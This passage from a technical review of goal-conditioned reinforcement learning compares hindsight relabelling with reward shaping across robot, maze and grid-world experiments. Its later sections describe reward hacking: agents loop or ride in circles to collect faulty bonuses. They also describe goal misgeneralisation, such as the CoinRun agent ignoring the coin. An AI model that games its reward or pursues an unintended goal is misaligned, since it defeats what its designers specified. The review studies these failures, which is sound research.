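In a second setup, the test stayed within familiar states. Agents trained with one of three boxes already on its target, then had to place all three. DQN's performance barely dropped, and most of the Monte Carlo methods also did well. A Monte Carlo version of DQN did poorly, probably because it explored too little. Monte Carlo methods have no explicit way to join episodes, so the carry-over most likely came from how the network treats similar situations. Enlarging the critic narrowed the gap between training and test for both kinds of method, and Bortkiewicz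 and colleagues conclude that critic size matters more than the choice of method.

Stitching from a fixed set of recordings is a stricter test, because the agent can't gather missing experience itself. *OGBench* (Park, Frans and colleagues, 2024) provides two versions of its maze recordings, one with long journeys and one in which no journey covers more than four squares. In the giant maze the goal can be up to 30 squares away (*Generative Trajectory Stitching through Diffusion Composition*, 2025), so the agent may have to join eight pieces. The table gives the best success rate among the six methods that Park and colleagues tested. Some newer methods do better on the benchmark's long-distance tasks.

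| Maze and body | Long journeys | Short pieces |
|---|---|---|
| Medium, point | 82% | 80% |
| Large, point | 86% | 84% |
| Giant, point | 68% | 50% |
| Medium, four-legged robot | 96% | 94% |
| Large, four-legged robot | 91% | 67% |
| Giant, four-legged robot | 65% | 2% |
| Medium, humanoid | 89% | 88% |
| Large, humanoid | 49% | 28% |
| Giant, humanoid | 12% | 3% |

Short pieces reduce success only slightly in the medium mazes. The drop grows with the length of the route, and in the larger mazes it is far greater for the four-legged robot than for the point. The choice of method also matters more here than it did in the box world. With short pieces in the giant maze, a method that learns a quasimetric moved the point to its goal half the time, while the other five methods never succeeded. The success rate of contrastive learning, a Monte Carlo method, fell from 95% to 53% with the four-legged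 robot in the medium maze, where the best method lost only two percentage points.

OGBench also contains a harder relative of bit-flipping. A robot arm presses buttons, and each press switches the colour of that button and its immediate neighbours. One press can change five buttons, whereas in ordinary bit-flipping the agent can deal with each bit separately. After training on recordings of random presses, the best of the six methods reached 95% of the test patterns with 9 buttons, 26% with 16, 14% with 20 and 12% with 24. The number of possible colour patterns grows from 512 with 9 buttons to about 16.8 million with 24. HER's success with fifty bits is therefore a poor guide to combinatorial tasks in general.

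### From nearby goals to distant ones

An agent that can join pieces of learned behaviour might be able to reach distant goals after training only on nearby ones. *Horizon Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (Myers, Ji and Eysenbach, 2025) proves that this is possible under certain conditions. The agent in the paper learns a distance between states and always picks the action that leaves the shortest learned distance to the goal.

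Suppose an agent acts perfectly whenever the goal is fewer than ten steps away. A goal fewer than twenty steps away has a waypoint about halfway along the best route, within that range. If the agent takes the same action for the distant goal as it would for the waypoint, that action is correct, so it acts perfectly up to twenty steps. The same reasoning extends this to forty steps, eighty and so on.

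The argument depends on a waypoint where the distance to it plus the distance from it to the goal equals the total distance. A quasimetric network guarantees only that the total is no greater than this sum. For example, the true distance capped at ten steps also satisfies that rule, but it gives no direction toward a goal fifty steps away. The proof also assumes that the agent succeeds at every nearby goal from every starting point, so it doesn't cover places the agent has never been.

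In practice, the success rate falls each time the distance to the goal doubles. Myers and colleagues use η for the fraction of the success rate that remains after each doubling. In a simple navigation task, η was about 0.5 for contrastive methods that measure straight-line distance between embeddings and about 0.8 for one that uses a quasimetric. If an agent always succeeds at ten steps, four doublings to 160 steps would reduce its success rate to about 6% with an η of 0.5, or 41% with an η of 0.8. They also trained a simulated four-legged robot on goals at most 10 metres away, and no method generalised perfectly to longer distances.

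In the box world, using a quasimetric slowed learning and lowered success. Bortkiewicz and colleagues say this is because every journey there takes the same number of steps in both directions, so the network gains nothing from a distance that depends on direction.

Deeper networks can also help an agent reach goals farther away than those it trained on. Wang and colleagues trained a four-legged robot in a U-shaped maze with goals at most 3 units from the start, then tested it on goals farther around the bend. A 4-layer network reached only the easiest test goal, 4 units away. A 16-layer network had moderate success, and a 64-layer network sometimes reached even the hardest goal.

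In a separate experiment on why depth helps, one network collected experience while a deep and a shallow network both learned from it. The deep learner did much better than the shallow one when the collector was deep, but both did badly when the collector was shallow. Extra capacity evidently helps an agent use varied experience but can't make up for a lack of it. Extra depth also did little for contrastive learning on OGBench's fixed recordings.

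### Goals in a new region

Extrapolation is difficult because the training data may fit several rules that lead to different actions for new goals. Suppose every training target in the bit-flipping task begins with 0. The agent could learn to make the first bit match the target's, or to always make it 0. Both rules work perfectly in training, so more training on the same targets won't distinguish them, but only the first works on a target that begins with 1.

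A designer can remove the ambiguity by changing the input. If the network sees only which bits of the state differ from the target, its first input will vary during training even though the target's first bit never changes. A target that begins with 1 then produces no unfamiliar input. For thirteen bits, this change also reduces 67 million pairs of state and target to 8,192 patterns of differences. The change works because inverting the same bits in both the state and the target doesn't affect which flips are best.

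Tangri, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Equivariant Goal Conditioned Contrastive Reinforcement Learning*, use a similar symmetry for robot arms. Rotating the scene, the goal and the arm's movement together around a vertical axis should leave the value of the movement unchanged:

Q*(ρs, ρa, ρg) = Q*(s, a, g)

where ρ is the rotation. They built a network that obeys this equation for eight evenly spaced rotations. They then trained contrastive agents to push or lift an object to goals in one quadrant of the workspace and tested them on goals from all four.

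The ordinary and symmetric agents both did worse than agents trained on the whole workspace, but the symmetric agents did better on the test than the ordinary ones and varied less between runs. The eight rotations include a quarter turn, and repeating it carries the training quadrant onto each of the others, so we would expect no loss if the symmetry were perfect. Tabletop tasks are only approximately symmetric, which may explain part of the remaining drop.

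Researchers often don't know a suitable symmetry in advance, so they have looked for learning methods that extrapolate better from recorded data. In *What is Essential for Unseen Goal Generalization of Offline Goal-conditioned RL?*, Yang, Lin and colleagues (2023) found that methods that copy recorded actions, giving more weight to the better ones, generalised to unseen goals better than methods that deliberately give low values to actions missing from the data.

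*Bilinear Flow Policy* (Jung, Sangeetha and colleagues, 2026) trains robots to imitate demonstrations and has the network learn how behaviour should change when the goal changes. Given a new combination of observation and goal, x, the policy selects a demonstrated example a, called the *anchor*, and computes the difference δ = x − a. In simplified terms, it then predicts the action from the dot product of two short lists of numbers, one computed from the anchor and the other from the difference. The anchor and the difference may each be familiar even when their combination isn't, so the policy can extrapolate to x by combining familiar parts in a new way.

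For example, suppose the demonstrations cover targets at distances from 1 to 10 and the right force for a throw is the square of the distance. Since

(a + δ)² = a² + 2aδ + δ²

the dot product of (a², a, 1) and (1, 2δ, δ²) gives the right force at any distance. For a target at 12, an anchor of 10 and a difference of 2 give 100 + 40 + 4 = 144. The demonstrations include a target at 10 and many pairs of targets that are 2 apart. A target at 20 is a different matter, because no two demonstrated targets are 10 apart and the network has never had to handle such a difference. Jung and colleagues prove a bound on the error at unseen goals under two main assumptions that correspond to these conditions: short lists must be enough to capture the relation, and the training data must cover the differences that arise.

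In simulation, their policy succeeded on 79% of attempts at unseen goals, compared with 58% for the best other method designed to extrapolate and 30% for a standard policy. It still succeeded on 97% of attempts at familiar goals. On two tasks with a physical robot, the three success rates on unseen goals were 50%, 39% and 18%, respectively. These robots copied demonstrations, so the results don't show whether an agent could have discovered the behaviour from rewards.

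A more powerful network did not make up for a lack of structure in the policy. When Jung and colleagues gave one to the standard policy, its success on unseen goals fell from 30% to 20%, although it still handled nearly all the familiar ones. The same change raised their own policy's success on unseen goals from 59% to 69%. Larger networks had helped in the box world, but there the agents had already met all the states and goals separately. For goals outside the demonstrations, a larger network may just have more ways to fit the familiar cases.

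### When to expect carry-over

Learning about one goal is likely to carry over to another when the agent has met every part of the new problem, only the combination is new, and its inputs or network let it recognise those parts. This always depends on an assumption about the task. Coordinates help if nearby goals require similar behaviour, and rows of bits help if the agent can handle each bit separately. A symmetric network needs a task that stays the same under rotation, and matrix factorisation needs values that can be captured by a few numbers for each state and goal.

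Choosing one of these assumptions supplies knowledge, as designing a potential does. A potential describes which states are promising, whereas these assumptions describe how goals relate to one another, so a single correct assumption can serve a very large number of goals. A wrong one can spread mistakes just as widely, for example when a wall separates two goals with similar coordinates. The agent then has to train on the new goals themselves, though the head start that Schaul and colleagues measured suggests that this can still take far less data than training from scratch.

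## Which method learns when success is rare?

Neither shaped rewards nor goal relabelling has consistently performed better when researchers have tested both on the same tasks. Relabelling works best when even clumsy behaviour produces many different outcomes, as when an untrained robot arm knocks a box around a table, while shaping works best when the designer can define progress accurately. Most of the comparisons use crude shaping based only on distance to the goal, so they provide less evidence about potential-based shaping than they may seem to.

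### Distance rewards on the robot arm

After solving their three robot-arm tasks with HER and sparse rewards, Andrychowicz and colleagues replaced the sparse reward with

r = λ|g − s|^p − |g − s'|^p

Here g is the target position, and s and s' are the positions of the object before and after the action. They tried λ = 0 and λ = 1, each with p = 1 and p = 2. With λ = 0, the reward is minus the object's remaining distance to the target, or minus the square of that distance. With λ = 1, the reward is the amount by which the action reduces the distance or its square.

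DDPG, with or without HER, failed on all three tasks with every shaped reward, including the one that did best, −|g − s'|². Rescaling the distances, clipping large ones and adding a term that drew the gripper toward the object didn't help either.

Andrychowicz and colleagues offer two explanations. One is that the reward doesn't match the criterion for success, which is only that the object is within a set radius of the target at the end of the episode. The other is that the reward penalises clumsy contact. An arm that can't yet control the box often moves it the wrong way and may learn not to touch it at all, which they saw in some of their runs.

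A small calculation shows how that can happen. Suppose the box is 20 cm from the target, a clumsy touch moves it 5 cm, and the reward has λ = 1 and p = 2. Moving the box straight toward the target earns 400 − 225 = 175, and moving it directly away earns 400 − 625 = −225. An arm that is equally likely to do either loses 25 per touch on average, whereas leaving the box alone earns 0. With λ = 0 the rewards are all lower, but touching the box is still worse by 25 on average. The sparse reward is −1 in all these cases, so it doesn't discourage the arm from touching the box, and relabelling makes each touch a success at some other target.

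As noted earlier, these rewards aren't potential-based. The λ = 1 versions come close, though, because they reward the change in a potential, Φ(s) = −|g − s|^p. Write D and D' for |g − s|^p and |g − s'|^p. With the experiment's γ of 0.98,

D − D' = −0.02D' + [ 0.98 × (−D') − (−D) ]

The part in brackets is a correct potential-based bonus. The rest, −0.02D', is the λ = 0 reward divided by 50. So the λ = 1 versions use potential-based shaping, but they apply it to a task in which the arm must keep the object close to the target at every step. Shaping the original task would require a reward of the sparse −1 or 0 plus D − 0.98D'. The experiment didn't include that reward, so it didn't test potential-based shaping of a sparse reward.

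Clipping the training targets to between −50 and 0 may also have put the λ = 1 versions at a disadvantage. These versions reward progress, so good actions have positive values. If the same limits applied here, those values would have been cut to 0, and pushing the box to the target would have been valued no higher than leaving it alone. This can't explain why the λ = 0 versions failed, since their values are never positive.

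*Multi-Goal Reinforcement Learning*, a follow-up study, weakens the result further. Plappert, Andrychowicz and colleagues (2018) trained DDPG with and without HER on sparse rewards and on dense, distance-based ones. Four of the tasks used a robotic arm, and three of those were close to the earlier ones. In a harder set, a simulated robotic hand had to position its fingertips or turn a block, an egg or a pen. This time HER did learn from dense rewards, though it did better with sparse ones. Without HER, DDPG usually did better with dense rewards than with sparse ones, but it still fell well short of HER on all but the easiest arm task and often learned nothing on the hand tasks.

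Plappert and colleagues suggest that sparse rewards suit HER because the network only has to distinguish success from failure. With a dense reward, it has to reproduce a complicated function of distances and rotations. A dense reward also favours direct strategies. For example, a reward for reducing the remaining angle encourages the hand to start turning a block at once, even though it may be best to grip it properly first.

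These results suggest that once relabelling provides enough successes, a distance reward adds little and can hinder learning. *PPAAS* (2025), a paper on choosing component sizes for analogue circuits, notes that adding HER to an already dense reward without adapting it can also make learning less efficient.

### Potential-based shaping of a sparse reward

In *Plan-Based Relaxed Reward Shaping for Goal-Directed Tasks*, Schubert, Oguz and Toussaint (2021) tested potential-based shaping on a simulated pushing task much like the one HER had solved. The reward was 1 when the box was close enough to its target and 0 otherwise. They wrote a rough plan by hand as a sequence of positions for the box and the arm's tip. The arm couldn't follow the plan exactly because one movement in ten was random. They scored each state higher the closer it was to the plan and the further along the plan it was.

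Forty agents trained with DDPG on each of three rewards: the sparse reward alone, the sparse reward with the score as a potential, and the sparse reward with the score itself as the reward for every step when the box was off target. After 1,500 episodes, none of the agents with the sparse reward alone or the potential succeeded consistently, while some of those that received the score directly did so after about 300. On an easier version of the task, most of the agents that received the score directly succeeded, but only one of the 40 with the potential did.

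Schubert and colleagues trace the difference to the way potential-based bonuses cancel. In their toy example, an agent has to walk right to a flag and then grab it. The flag's position has potential 0.5 and γ is 0.7. Suppose the agent has only learned to walk right, so it reaches the flag and keeps pressing against the end of the row. Arriving earns a bonus of 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.35. Every later step there brings a penalty of 0.15, and the discounted penalties also total 0.35, so walking right is worth exactly 0. If the agent instead receives 0.5 directly for each step at the flag, arriving and staying is worth 0.5/0.3, or about 1.67.

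The value of 0 is correct, because walking to the flag without grabbing it achieves nothing. But it doesn't help an agent that needs to spend time near the flag before it can discover grabbing. The direct reward encourages the agent to walk to the flag even when it doesn't grab it, but comes with a weaker guarantee. Under suitable discounting, the agent still ends up in the right place, but not necessarily by the best route.

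The potential may also have been badly scaled. It reached 25 at the end of the plan and γ was 0.9, so the agent received a penalty of 2.5 for each step it stayed there, more than the task's reward of 1. At any point on the plan, a correct move earned a positive bonus only if it raised the potential by more than a ninth. Müller and Kudenko identified this problem with positive potentials, and a shifted potential like theirs might have worked better.

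Jeon and colleagues also had trouble with the discount factor when they trained a simulated humanoid to run. Learning was much more stable when they set γ to 1 in the bonus, which gives up the strict guarantee. They then compared a basic reward, the same reward with direct bonuses for posture and symmetry, and the same reward with those bonuses in potential-based form, using ten runs of each.

The potential-based agents learned only slightly faster and scored slightly higher, but their results were more consistent, with a variance between runs of 0.95, compared with 1.91 for direct bonuses and 2.03 for the basic reward. Their performance also held up much better when Jeon and colleagues varied the weight of each bonus from a tenth to ten times its tuned value. With a large direct bonus for staying upright, the robot kept its torso straight but ran worse as a result.

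This supports using potential-based shaping to make rewards easier to tune, but it doesn't show that shaping helps when success is rare. The humanoid's basic reward already scored how well it matched a commanded speed at every step. The humanoid was also trained with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a policy-gradient method, and the theory described earlier predicts that shaping makes such methods learn only slightly faster.

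### Dead ends

A distance reward can also lead an agent into a dead end. In *Keeping Your Distance*, Trott, Zheng and colleagues (2019) used PPO to train a point to move through a maze, with a reward based on how close to the goal it finished. In every run it learned to enter a corridor that reduced its straight-line distance to the goal, and it never found the way round. The end of such a corridor is a *local optimum*, where every small change of behaviour lowers the reward, although a very different route would earn more.

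To get agents out of local optima, Trott and colleagues run two attempts at a time from the same start toward the same goal. Each attempt is rewarded for finishing near the goal and penalised for finishing near the place where the other one ended. An attempt that reaches the goal earns 1. Any other attempt earns

the lower of 0 and d(s, ḡ) − d(s, g)

where s is where the attempt ended, g is the goal, ḡ is where the other attempt ended, and d is distance.

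Suppose one attempt ends in a dead end 3 units from the goal. If the other ends 3.2 units from the goal and 0.3 from the dead end, it earns 0.3 − 3.2 = −2.9. If it ends 5 units from the goal and 4 from the dead end, it earns 4 − 5 = −1. A plain distance reward would have scored the spot beside the dead end higher, at −3.2 rather than −5. The attempt that ends closer to the goal is left out of training unless it succeeds or the two finish close together, so the agent isn't taught to return to the dead end. As the agent learns to reach the goal, the reward becomes the sparse one again.

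Trott and colleagues compared this method with HER and with the plain distance reward, using five runs of each.

| Task | Plain distance reward | HER with sparse reward | Paired attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Point in a maze | never reached the goal | found the goal in 1 run of 5 | found it in all 5 |
| Four-legged robot in a U-shaped maze | never reached the goal | found the goal in 3 of 5, but never became reliable | found it in all 5 |
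| Copying a pattern on a grid of pixels | no progress | learned quickly | learned |

HER avoids the local optimum because it doesn't reward closeness, but in mazes the agent at first reaches only places on its own side of the wall. Relabelling therefore teaches it to reach those places, while the real goals are in a region it has never visited. As the previous section showed, learning carries over poorly to such regions. A bonus for surprising situations did about as badly as HER, finding the goal in one run of five in the point maze and two of five in the other.

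The distance reward also failed in the pixel task, which has no walls. The agent moves around a blank 13 × 13 grid, switching pixels on or off until they match a given pattern. The distance is the number of wrong pixels. If the pattern has 20 pixels on, switching on a random pixel increases the distance 88% of the time, so an untrained agent soon learns never to switch anything, much as the arm learned not to touch the box. The bit-flipping task is easier in this respect, because about half the bits start out wrong and a random flip is as likely to reduce the distance as to increase it.

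Part of the failure comes from the learning algorithm. DQN gradually learned the pixel task without HER when it received the distance reward after every step. Trott and colleagues suggest that DQN's forced random actions kept it switching pixels. PPO doesn't force random actions. All their plain distance results in the table come from PPO, while HER needs an off-policy algorithm, so the table compares combinations of reward and algorithm. Some of the gaps may be due to the algorithm.

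The same thing happened in a larger Minecraft test, where the agent had to build a given structure from blocks. With the plain distance reward, the agent stopped placing blocks within about 1,000 episodes, but with paired attempts it learned to build the structures accurately. Trott and colleagues did not include HER in this comparison.

### One goal or many

HER can also help when the designer cares about only one goal. Andrychowicz and colleagues repeated their arm experiments with the same target in every episode. DDPG with HER did much better than plain DDPG, but it learned more slowly than it had with varied targets. The researchers therefore recommend training on many goals even if only one matters.

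Reviewer 3 of the paper by Andrychowicz and colleagues objected that the two success rates were measured on different goals. The single target might have been harder than average. If the varied targets included many close to the box, the average success rate would rise early even if the agent took just as long to learn the hard ones. The comparison doesn't support the recommendation unless both agents are tested on the same target. *DISCOVER* (2025), which selects practice goals automatically, avoids this problem because its agent learns a policy for many goals but is evaluated on only one target goal.

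The contrastive agents of Liu and colleagues showed the opposite pattern: they learned better when they pursued only the hard goal than when they practised on a range of goals. In both experiments, even the agent with one target learned about other goals in hindsight, so the conditions differed only in which goals the agent pursued while collecting experience. The two findings are compatible because a single target is enough if pursuing it takes the agent to new situations, as it did for the contrastive agents. If it doesn't, easier targets can provide that variety.

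### Rewards written by language models

A reward based only on distance is easy to write but often poor. Language models can now write more detailed rewards, which reduces the work of shaping. In *When LLM Reward Design Fails*, Wang, Tang and colleagues (2026) had Claude Haiku 4.5 write reward functions for small grid worlds in which an agent might have to find a key, unlock a door and reach a goal. The functions could use information such as the agent's position and what it was carrying. After a short trial run, the model received the results and a list of common mistakes, and could revise its function up to three times.

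The table gives average success rates over ten runs, measured on the last 100 of 3,000 training episodes with PPO.

| Task | Sparse reward only | Model's first reward | After revision | Human-written reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Key and door, 5 × 5 grid | 99.8% | 85.3% | 99.7% | 99.9% |
| Key and door, 8 × 8 grid | 2.3% | 58.3% | 97.6% | 100.0% |
| Corridor with a key | 11.7% | 31.2% | 86.7% | 29.2% |
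| Gap in a wall of lava | 64.4% | 38.2% | 54.4% | 63.1% |
| Four rooms | 27.2% | 19.9% | 23.3% | 17.7% |
| Six rooms in a row | 0.0% | 0.5% | 0.3% | 0.0% |

Shaping made the largest difference on the 8 × 8 grid and in the corridor, where success was rare and there were clear stages to reward. Even after longer training of 4,500 episodes, success without shaping reached only 4.7% on the 8 × 8 grid and 12.9% in the corridor. But shaping hurt performance where the agent could already learn from the sparse reward, as in the lava task. Even a human-written reward hurt performance in the four rooms, where the task has only one stage and so no key or door to reward along the way.

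The model's first attempts were unreliable. On the 8 × 8 grid, the choice of reward function accounted for an estimated 96% of the variation in results, and random differences in training accounted for almost none. One function gave 0.02 for every step forward, so the agent walked in circles to collect it and succeeded only about 5% of the time. The bicycle agent from 1998 exploited much the same loophole.

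Better instructions removed much of the risk. When Wang and colleagues gave the models a complete description of the environment and warned them about common mistakes from the start, Claude Opus 5's first rewards averaged 91.1% on the 8 × 8 grid and 84.2% in the corridor. Revision raised both to 99.9%. DeepSeek V4 Pro reached 99.5% on the grid on its first attempt, but only 62.7% in the corridor. None of the gains from revision in this test was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons, so much of the benefit seems to come from telling the model what to avoid.

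The rewards were not potential-based, and Wang and colleagues didn't train agents with relabelled goals. Their results show that detailed shaping can solve tasks where success is rare, but not that it would beat HER on them.

Another option is to train a model to score progress instead of having one write code. *DenseReward* (2026) adds such scores to the sparse success reward on LIBERO, a set of simulated robot tasks. PPO then performed as well as or better than with the sparse reward alone. The robot's policy had already learned from demonstrations, so this too is an easier test than learning from scratch.

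### Distance, variety and subgoals

A distance reward works well when the straight line to the goal is also a good route. *Intention-Conditioned Flow Occupancy Models* (2025) describes two tasks in which a robot arm reaches for a target. Training a weaker method with the negative distance to the target as its reward, while still testing it on the original sparse task, made its gap to the paper's own method 3.6 times smaller.

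Schubert and colleagues compared potentials for pushing a box to a target. A potential based only on the box's distance to the target worked best when the arm could push the box straight there. When the arm first had to go round to the other side of the box, that potential failed, and those based on the plan did better. Going round the box doesn't change its distance to the target, so the distance potential gives no guidance until the arm is in position.

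Relabelling helps only if early attempts differ in whatever the goal describes. Knocking a box around a table produces many box positions, and switching pixels produces many patterns. In the key-and-door task, an untrained agent would end its episodes in many places, but nearly always with the door still locked. Relabelling those episodes would teach it to walk around the first room. It would have to open the door by chance before it could learn to do so, unless someone added goals such as holding the key.

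Both weaknesses remain. *Dynamic Object Masks as Goal Representations for Visual Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (2025) notes that distance rewards are still vulnerable to local optima and that HER still needs a lot of experience in complex environments. *Improving Offline Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning via Selective Reward Stimulation* (2026) says that shaped rewards have brought substantial improvements but are still difficult to design well.

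None of these experiments gave both methods the same subgoals, a comparison that Reviewer 1 of the HER paper wanted. The key-and-door task would suit it well. One agent would receive a potential that rises when it picks up the key and again when it opens the door. The other would receive "holding the key" and "door open" as extra goals for relabelling. Both would use the same off-policy algorithm. The pixel task comes closest, because the distance reward and HER's test of success both used the same count of wrong pixels. HER learned far better there than PPO did with the distance reward, but the algorithms differed, so the whole improvement can't be attributed to relabelling.

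## What each method does to the specification of the task

The designer must specify different things for each method, and mistakes in them show up in different ways. Reward shaping requires the task's own reward and a measure of progress, which can be a plain bonus or a potential. Training on many goals with hindsight relabelling requires a goal space, a success predicate and a mapping from any state to a goal it achieves. The designer also chooses the training goals, which in the pushing task of Andrychowicz and colleagues were points in a 30 × 30 cm square on the table.

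Both methods depend on the success predicate, because a sparse reward is that predicate written as a number. Reward shaping also specifies a measure of progress, which can reward the wrong behaviour. Generalisation across goals instead specifies a range of training goals, which can leave open what the agent will do on goals outside that range.

### Rewards for the wrong behaviour

The bicycle agent rode in circles because this was a good way to collect its faulty reward, a behaviour researchers call *specification gaming* or *reward hacking*. *Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance* (Khabibullaev and Dandekar, 2026) deliberately tests a reward with the same fault. The agent must cross a 9 × 9 grid through the single opening in a wall or a strip of lava, and it sees only the squares near it. In one version, it earned a bonus whenever its straight-line distance to the goal fell and lost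 nothing when the distance rose. Walking back and forth between two neighbouring squares takes six actions, including the turns, and can earn about 0.118 per lap. With γ = 0.99, doing this forever is worth about 2.0, while the task's own reward for reaching the goal is at most 1. The agent learned the task in none of the 20 runs with this bonus.

A designer can find this kind of fault without training an agent. *Calculus on MDPs* (Jenner, van Hoof and Gleave, 2022) compares shaping potentials to potentials in physics, where the energy needed to move between two points doesn't depend on the route. Similarly, a potential-based bonus gives the same discounted total for any two routes with the same start, end and number of steps.

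In the earlier row of positions, the designer added 3 for each move to the right. An agent next to the goal can enter it and wait there for two steps, earning no bonus, or it can step left, step right and then enter, earning 3, also in three steps. The totals differ, so the bonus isn't potential-based. After the repair, which subtracted 3 for each move to the left, both routes earn 0.

Bonuses that the agent can collect only once are safer than repeated ones, which can make it worthwhile to delay the end of the episode. But Wang and colleagues, who had language models write rewards for grid worlds, point out that a one-time bonus for a milestone can still change which route scores best, even though it can't accumulate. If picking up a key earns 0.5, an agent may fetch a key it doesn't need.

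Longer reward functions are harder to check by eye, and researchers have built tools to help. *Preprocessing Reward Functions for Interpretability* (2022) treats rewards that differ only by potential shaping as equivalent and searches among them for one that is easier to read. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024) uses a distance between rewards that is zero exactly when both rank all policies the same way. Computing this distance requires knowing how actions change states. These tools can show that a shaped reward has departed from the sparse one, but not that the sparse reward matches what the designer wants.

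### How much a potential protects

Potential-based shaping passes such comparisons by construction, because it shifts every policy's value equally and so keeps all policies in order.

This is a stronger property than preserving the optimal policies. Suppose an agent makes a single choice that ends the episode, and its three options earn 10, 5 and 0. With a potential of 4 in the starting state, they earn 6, 1 and −4. A different change to the reward might make them earn 10, 0 and 9. This also preserves the optimal policy, because the first option is still the best. But an agent that never discovers the first option will learn to pick the third, which was originally the worst.

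Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, describe every change that preserves a task's optimal policies. The designer may pick any new value ψ(s) for each state, and then any reward R' for which

the expected value of R' + γψ(s') = ψ(s) for the best actions in s, and is less than ψ(s) for all others

The other actions can fall short by any amount, so their order can change. Skalse and colleagues note that someone whose algorithm may not find the best policy may want to preserve the whole order. This recipe also requires knowing the best actions in advance, so it does little to help a designer who hasn't solved the task.

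Skalse and Abate (2022) showed in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that only three kinds of reward change, alone or combined, preserve the whole order of policies in a given environment. These are potential shaping, multiplying the reward by a positive constant, and *S'-redistribution*, which moves reward between the possible outcomes of an action without changing the action's average reward.

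Redistributing reward among an action's possible outcomes while keeping the same average is safe only if the environment stays the same. Suppose a robot's jump lands on a ledge half the time and in a ditch half the time, and both outcomes earn 0. Changing the rewards to 10 for the ledge and −10 for the ditch leaves the average at 0, so every policy keeps its expected return. If a better motor then raises the chance of reaching the ledge to 90%, the average becomes 8, and the robot may start jumping even though the original task gives it no reason to. Skalse and colleagues show that if the effects of every action change, redistribution could make any policy look optimal. Potential shaping preserves the order of policies even when the effects of actions change.

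Jenner and colleagues prove that even if the designer knows certain moves are impossible, only potential-based bonuses are safe for every task reward and every environment consistent with that knowledge. Their proof assumes that when a state has several possible successors, different actions could lead to them.

All these theorems compare policies, but they don't determine which policy the agent will have when training stops, and a potential can make that policy worse. In Khabibullaev and Dandekar's lava task, one potential was the negative straight-line distance to the goal, scaled to −1 at the start. Final states, including death in lava, must have potential 0. Halfway to the goal, stepping into lava therefore brings a bonus of about 0.5, while the best step toward the goal brings about 0.12.

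Over a whole episode, the discounted bonuses sum to 1 whether the agent dies or reaches the goal, so dying is never the best policy. But the learning algorithm, PPO, relies heavily on individual steps and short stretches, and this potential more than doubled the number of deaths in lava early in training. For a physical robot, those early deaths could be expensive even if the final policy were perfect.

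In the lava task, agents learned faster with a potential based on the shortest path around obstacles than with the sparse reward or the straight-line potential. But in the version with a wall, when agents could see only a 5 × 5 area, some runs with the shortest-path potential got stuck in loops and never learned. Khabibullaev and Dandekar suspected that the loops came from the small bonus that a negative potential gives for standing still. Shifting the potential removed that bonus but not the loops, so the cause remains unclear.

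A designer who tracks the undiscounted sum of shaped reward can also miss such a failure. Suppose one agent stays near the start for all 324 steps of an episode and another reaches the goal in 20. Without discounting, the first collects about 3.24 in shaped reward and the second about 2.04. With discounting, the totals are about 0.96 and 1.78. The theorem covers only the discounted totals, so a plot of the undiscounted sum could make a looping agent look better. It's safer to judge agents by the task's own reward.

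### Correct rewards, wrong behaviour

Training on many goals leaves the reward for each goal exact, but the agent may fail on goals that were absent from training. In the earlier bit-flipping example, where every training target began with 0, the agent may set the first bit to 0 even when a new target begins with 1. The reward for that target is well defined, but training never used it, so the agent's behaviour depends on how the network generalises.

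In *Goal Misgeneralization*, Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) use the term *goal misgeneralisation* only when an agent has the abilities it needs to achieve the intended goal but behaves as if it were pursuing another. The term excludes agents that get stuck or act at random. They explain that goal misgeneralisation can occur because two settings of a network's parameters can perform equally well in training but behave differently in new situations. Which setting emerges depends on what the network learns most readily and on chance, including its random starting weights.

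The best-known example is in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), in which Langosco, Koch and colleagues trained an agent on CoinRun, a video game where a character runs through randomly generated levels full of obstacles and enemies. The only reward was 10 for collecting a coin, which was always at the right-hand end of the level during training. When they moved the coin elsewhere, the agent generally ignored it and ran to the end, still avoiding the obstacles.

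The reward was correct throughout, and shaping it would probably not have helped. In the training levels, getting closer to the coin was the same as getting closer to the right-hand end, so a potential based on distance to the coin would have rewarded both equally.

A success rate alone can hide this fault. In a follow-up, *CoinRun* (2023), the trained agent got the coin in 59.13% of the levels with random coin positions, but a baseline agent got it in 55.50%. The small gap could be because the trained agent was better at staying alive. It often picked up the coin only because the coin was in its path.

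More varied training helps a great deal, but the variety has to be of the right kind. Placing the coin at random in just 2% of CoinRun's training levels made agents much more likely to go for it. The levels were already randomly generated, which taught agents to handle new obstacles but did not teach them to look for the coin.

An agent can misgeneralise even when its training data show which goal is correct. Shah and colleagues trained an agent to collect apples while monsters chased it. It could also pick up shields, which gave protection but no reward. Training episodes lasted 25 steps, and monsters were almost always present. In 200-step tests, the agent often destroyed all the monsters and then kept collecting shields at the expense of apples. Agents trained on 100-step episodes didn't do this, because they had regularly experienced the grid without monsters.

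### What 108 agents went for

Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, studied more systematically what agents pursue when the reward doesn't determine the goal. They use "goal generalisation" to mean which object an agent heads for in a new situation, not how well it performs on new goals given as input. Their agents never receive a goal as input.

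Each training maze contained an object with a colour and a shape, such as a red cross. The agent received a reward of 1 for reaching it and −0.1 for every other step. Brown and Young trained 12 agents on one object each and 96 on one object followed by another. They then put every agent in mazes with two objects and recorded which it reached first. Some of the 24 test objects had a colour or shape absent from training. The objects made 276 pairs, and each agent had 100 attempts at each pair.

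The training reward didn't cover these choices, but the agents made them quite consistently. Brown and Young scored every object for each agent, much like a chess rating. In 89.73% of held-out pairs, excluding near-ties, the scores correctly predicted which object the agent would reach more often. This figure measures how predictable the preferences were, not how often an agent did what anyone wanted.

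Shape usually influenced the agents' choices more than colour did. Agents trained on black objects relied on shape especially strongly, and the maze walls were also black. Preferences from the first stage of training persisted through the second. When the two training objects shared a feature, the agent's preference for that feature grew, and it learned the second object's new feature only weakly.

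A simplified version of the model that Brown and Young use can reproduce much of this. An object's score is the sum of a score for its colour and a score for its shape. All scores start at 0, and training on an object raises its two scores equally until they add up to 1.

| Training so far | Red | Cross | Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red cross | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Red cross, then red diamond | 0.75 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
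| Red diamond, then red cross | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.5 |

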